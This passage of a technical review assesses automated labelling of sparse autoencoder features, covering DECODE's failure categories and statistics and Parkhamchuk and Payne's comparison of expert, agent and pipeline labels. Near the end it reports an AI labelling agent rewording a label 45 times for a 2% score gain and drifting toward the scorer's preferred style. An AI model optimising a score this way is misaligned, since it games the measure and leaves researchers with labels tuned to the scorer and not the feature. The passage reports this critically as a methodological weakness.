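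DECODE measures how far the labels agree by cutting them into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. The phrases of each label share a total weight of 1. If group $k$ contains phrases from $m_k$ explainers with a combined weight of $W_k$, the consensus score is

$$S=\frac13\sum_k\frac{m_k-1}{2}\,W_k$$

For example, suppose the labels are "measured amounts", "quantities with units" and "drug names", and the first two form a group. That group contributes $\tfrac12\times2=1$ and the third label contributes nothing, so the score is 0.33. If all three labels meant the same thing, the score would be 1.

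The user then works through three stages.

1. Structural soundness. DECODE lists pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.40, and the user decides whether the two features divide a concept in a sensible way.
2. Explanation adequacy. The user reads a feature's activating examples and judges whether the labels capture what they have in common. The examples come from four ranges of activation strength, so they aren't only the strongest.
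3. Failure attribution. For features with inadequate labels, the user decides what went wrong.

Every feature ends up in one of five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Step at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE |
| Well explained | The labels match the examples | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | Explainer |
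| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | SAE |

At each stage, a classifier learns from the user's decisions and applies them to the remaining features. Three researchers experienced with SAEs each completed the process separately in about two hours. In their final counts, 45 to 51% of features were well explained and 43 to 46% were noisy. The two explainer categories together made up 5 to 9%, and incoherent splitting less than half a percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so retraining it would help more than improving the explainers' prompts.

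One pair of features shows why the first stage matters. Feature 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Feature 13256 fires only on "state". One expert called the boundary arbitrary and classified the pair as incoherent splitting, which resembles the absorption described earlier. Both features have accurate labels, so changing the explainer, the scorer or the draw would probably not reveal a problem. The expert noticed the gap only by reading the two sets of examples side by side.

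### Does the evidence point to the SAE?

Almost all of the final categories came from the classifiers, since each expert assigned a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features. To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand. The table gives macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the five categories.

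| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features categorized by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Share of these that are noisy | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Share of the classifier's features that are noisy | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Macro-F1, by hand | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1, classifier | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The classifiers called features noisy about twice as often as the experts and were much less accurate. The claim that nearly half of all features are noisy therefore depends mostly on the less accurate judgements. Combining the three experts' results raised macro-F1 to 0.62. But every feature in the reference set had a category from at least one expert, so this figure does not measure performance on the thousands of features that no expert saw.

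The experts' own shares aren't a fair estimate for the whole SAE either, because DECODE selected the features they saw, first typical ones and then ones that were difficult for its classifier. In the first stage, they also saw only pairs with similar directions, which raised the share of incoherent splitting. Without that category, 26 to 29% of the features they categorized by hand were noisy, still well below the classifiers' share. But the hand counts may understate the share of noisy features. A feature could become "well explained" with a single decision in the second stage, while a noisy one needed another decision in the third. Features that the experts rejected in the second stage and didn't reach in the third are missing from the counts, and many of them may be noisy.

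The reference set has weaknesses too. One of the system's developers made the final decisions after reading the reasons Claude Opus 4.8 gave for its answers. Only 16 of the 233 features were cases of missed syntax and only 11 were cases of missed context, so deciding a few disputed features differently could change macro-F1 considerably. The low scores may also understate the classifiers' performance, because DECODE picked many of the features for being ambiguous.

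The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be when choosing between "well explained" and "noisy", the two categories that matter most for the conclusion. Their kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, but these values are very uncertain because, judging from the published totals, each pair of experts shared only 16 to 25 features. The experts and their classifiers found 67 to 87% of the features that were noisy according to the reference set, but only 55 to 75% of the well-explained ones. They therefore counted some features with good labels as failures.

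In the second stage, features with an average score below 0.35 count as failures without being inspected, and Kim and colleagues write that this threshold roughly balances the two categories. Unless the threshold applies to a rescaled average, a large share of the features scored well below the chance level of 0.5, which would suggest a fault in the scoring rather than in the SAE.

The remaining evidence comes from features the experts inspected themselves, where noisy features outnumbered the two explainer categories by 61 to 20. Each of the three experts found more noisy features than explainer errors, and it would take many mistakes to reverse that. This is reasonable evidence that the SAE caused more failures than the explainers did among the features shown, but it doesn't support an estimate for the whole SAE. A random sample of 200 features, judged by people who hadn't built the system,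 would estimate the noisy share to within about 7 percentage points.

Even then, "noisy" would mean only that nobody found a pattern in 20 examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, and features best described by their effect on the output, may need their own categories. One expert initially rejected the label "missing" for feature 10361, then noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and accepted it. Kim and colleagues suspect that the expert saw this pattern because they had read the labels first. Paulo and Belrose's intruder detection test could show whether a noisy feature's examples contain a pattern that the experts missed.

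### Do features set a ceiling on label scores?

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether a better explainer would help. They read the labels that EleutherAI's standard pipeline had produced for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven did not reflect that the feature was about the model's output, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read. For example, one label mentioned "short substrings" when the feature fired on tokens ending in "u".

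Every failure on Parkhamchuk and Payne's list is a failure of the label, whereas Kim and colleagues mostly blamed the SAE. The studies used different SAEs and different categories. Parkhamchuk and Payne had no category for a noisy feature, and DECODE has none for an output feature. The same feature could therefore be classed as an explainer failure in one study and an SAE failure in the other.

They then built an agent that could write test sentences, look at weaker activations, strengthen a feature and revise its label. They also asked human interpretability experts to label the same features with similar tools. The table gives average scores, in percent, for 27 features.

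| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for the pipeline. But 58% is the experts' detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages over three scores. The experts' equivalent average is 68%.

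Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits how well any explainer can do. They point out that scores fall for all three sources of labels when a feature's activation is spread over many tokens. The best labels for the five most diffuse features averaged 77%, compared with 92% for the five most concentrated ones. They also note that a feature's strongest activations often look tidy, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier.

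A ceiling could explain why the agent and the pipeline did about equally well, but not why the experts did worse, because all three labelled the same features. One feature fires on "so far", and the pipeline's label, which lists only that phrase, scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label also included "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. A scorer that applied this label correctly would still accept every text with "so far" in it, and few random negatives contain the other two phrases. The extra phrases should have barely lowered the score, so the scorer probably misapplied the label.

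Another expert label, for grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Both scores are far below chance, so the scorer must have consistently picked the wrong texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the label accurate when they tested it by hand.

The test may favour machine-written labels for several reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automatic labels and also did the scoring, so labels in its own style may have been easier for it to apply. The experts' labels also had to cover edge cases and mention effects on the output, neither of which raises a detection score. For one feature, the experts wrote that it anticipates words related to applications. This label scored 55%, while a label about the input scored 85.5%, but both could be right because one describes the output and the other describes the input. Precise boundaries don't raise the score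 either if the negatives are random. McCann proves that a detection score stays the same however many other features a label fits.

The embedding scores, which don't use a language model as scorer, are nearly equal for all three sources. This fits the explanation that the experts' labels were on the right subject and the scorer had trouble applying them. But embedding scores are the least sensitive of the three kinds of score, so they may have missed differences in quality.

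The agent once reworded a label 45 times to gain 2% instead of testing it further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like the pipeline's, because that style scored higher. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and the pipeline, so neither had reached the highest possible score.

Other studies also suggest that labels can improve without changing the features. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes agents that test and revise labels for features that are hard to interpret, and reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods. In Liu and colleagues' study, targeted revision raised the average score of output labels from 0.23 in one layer and 0.47 in another to about 0.7 in both. The SAEs stayed the same, so they can't have been the only cause of the low initial scores. Some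 of these gains may come from fitting labels to the scorer, as happened with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent.

The difference between diffuse and concentrated features suggests that some features limit how well any label can score, although it rests on only five features at each end. The experts' low scores are better evidence of a problem with the scorer. To test this, people who hadn't written any of the labels could replace the automatic scorer and use all three sets of labels to predict activations on the same texts. If the experts' labels then scored as well as the others, the automatic scorer was the problem. If they still scored lower, the labels themselves would be the more likely cause. If every label for the diffuse features still scored low, that would be stronger evidence that those features limit how well any label can score.
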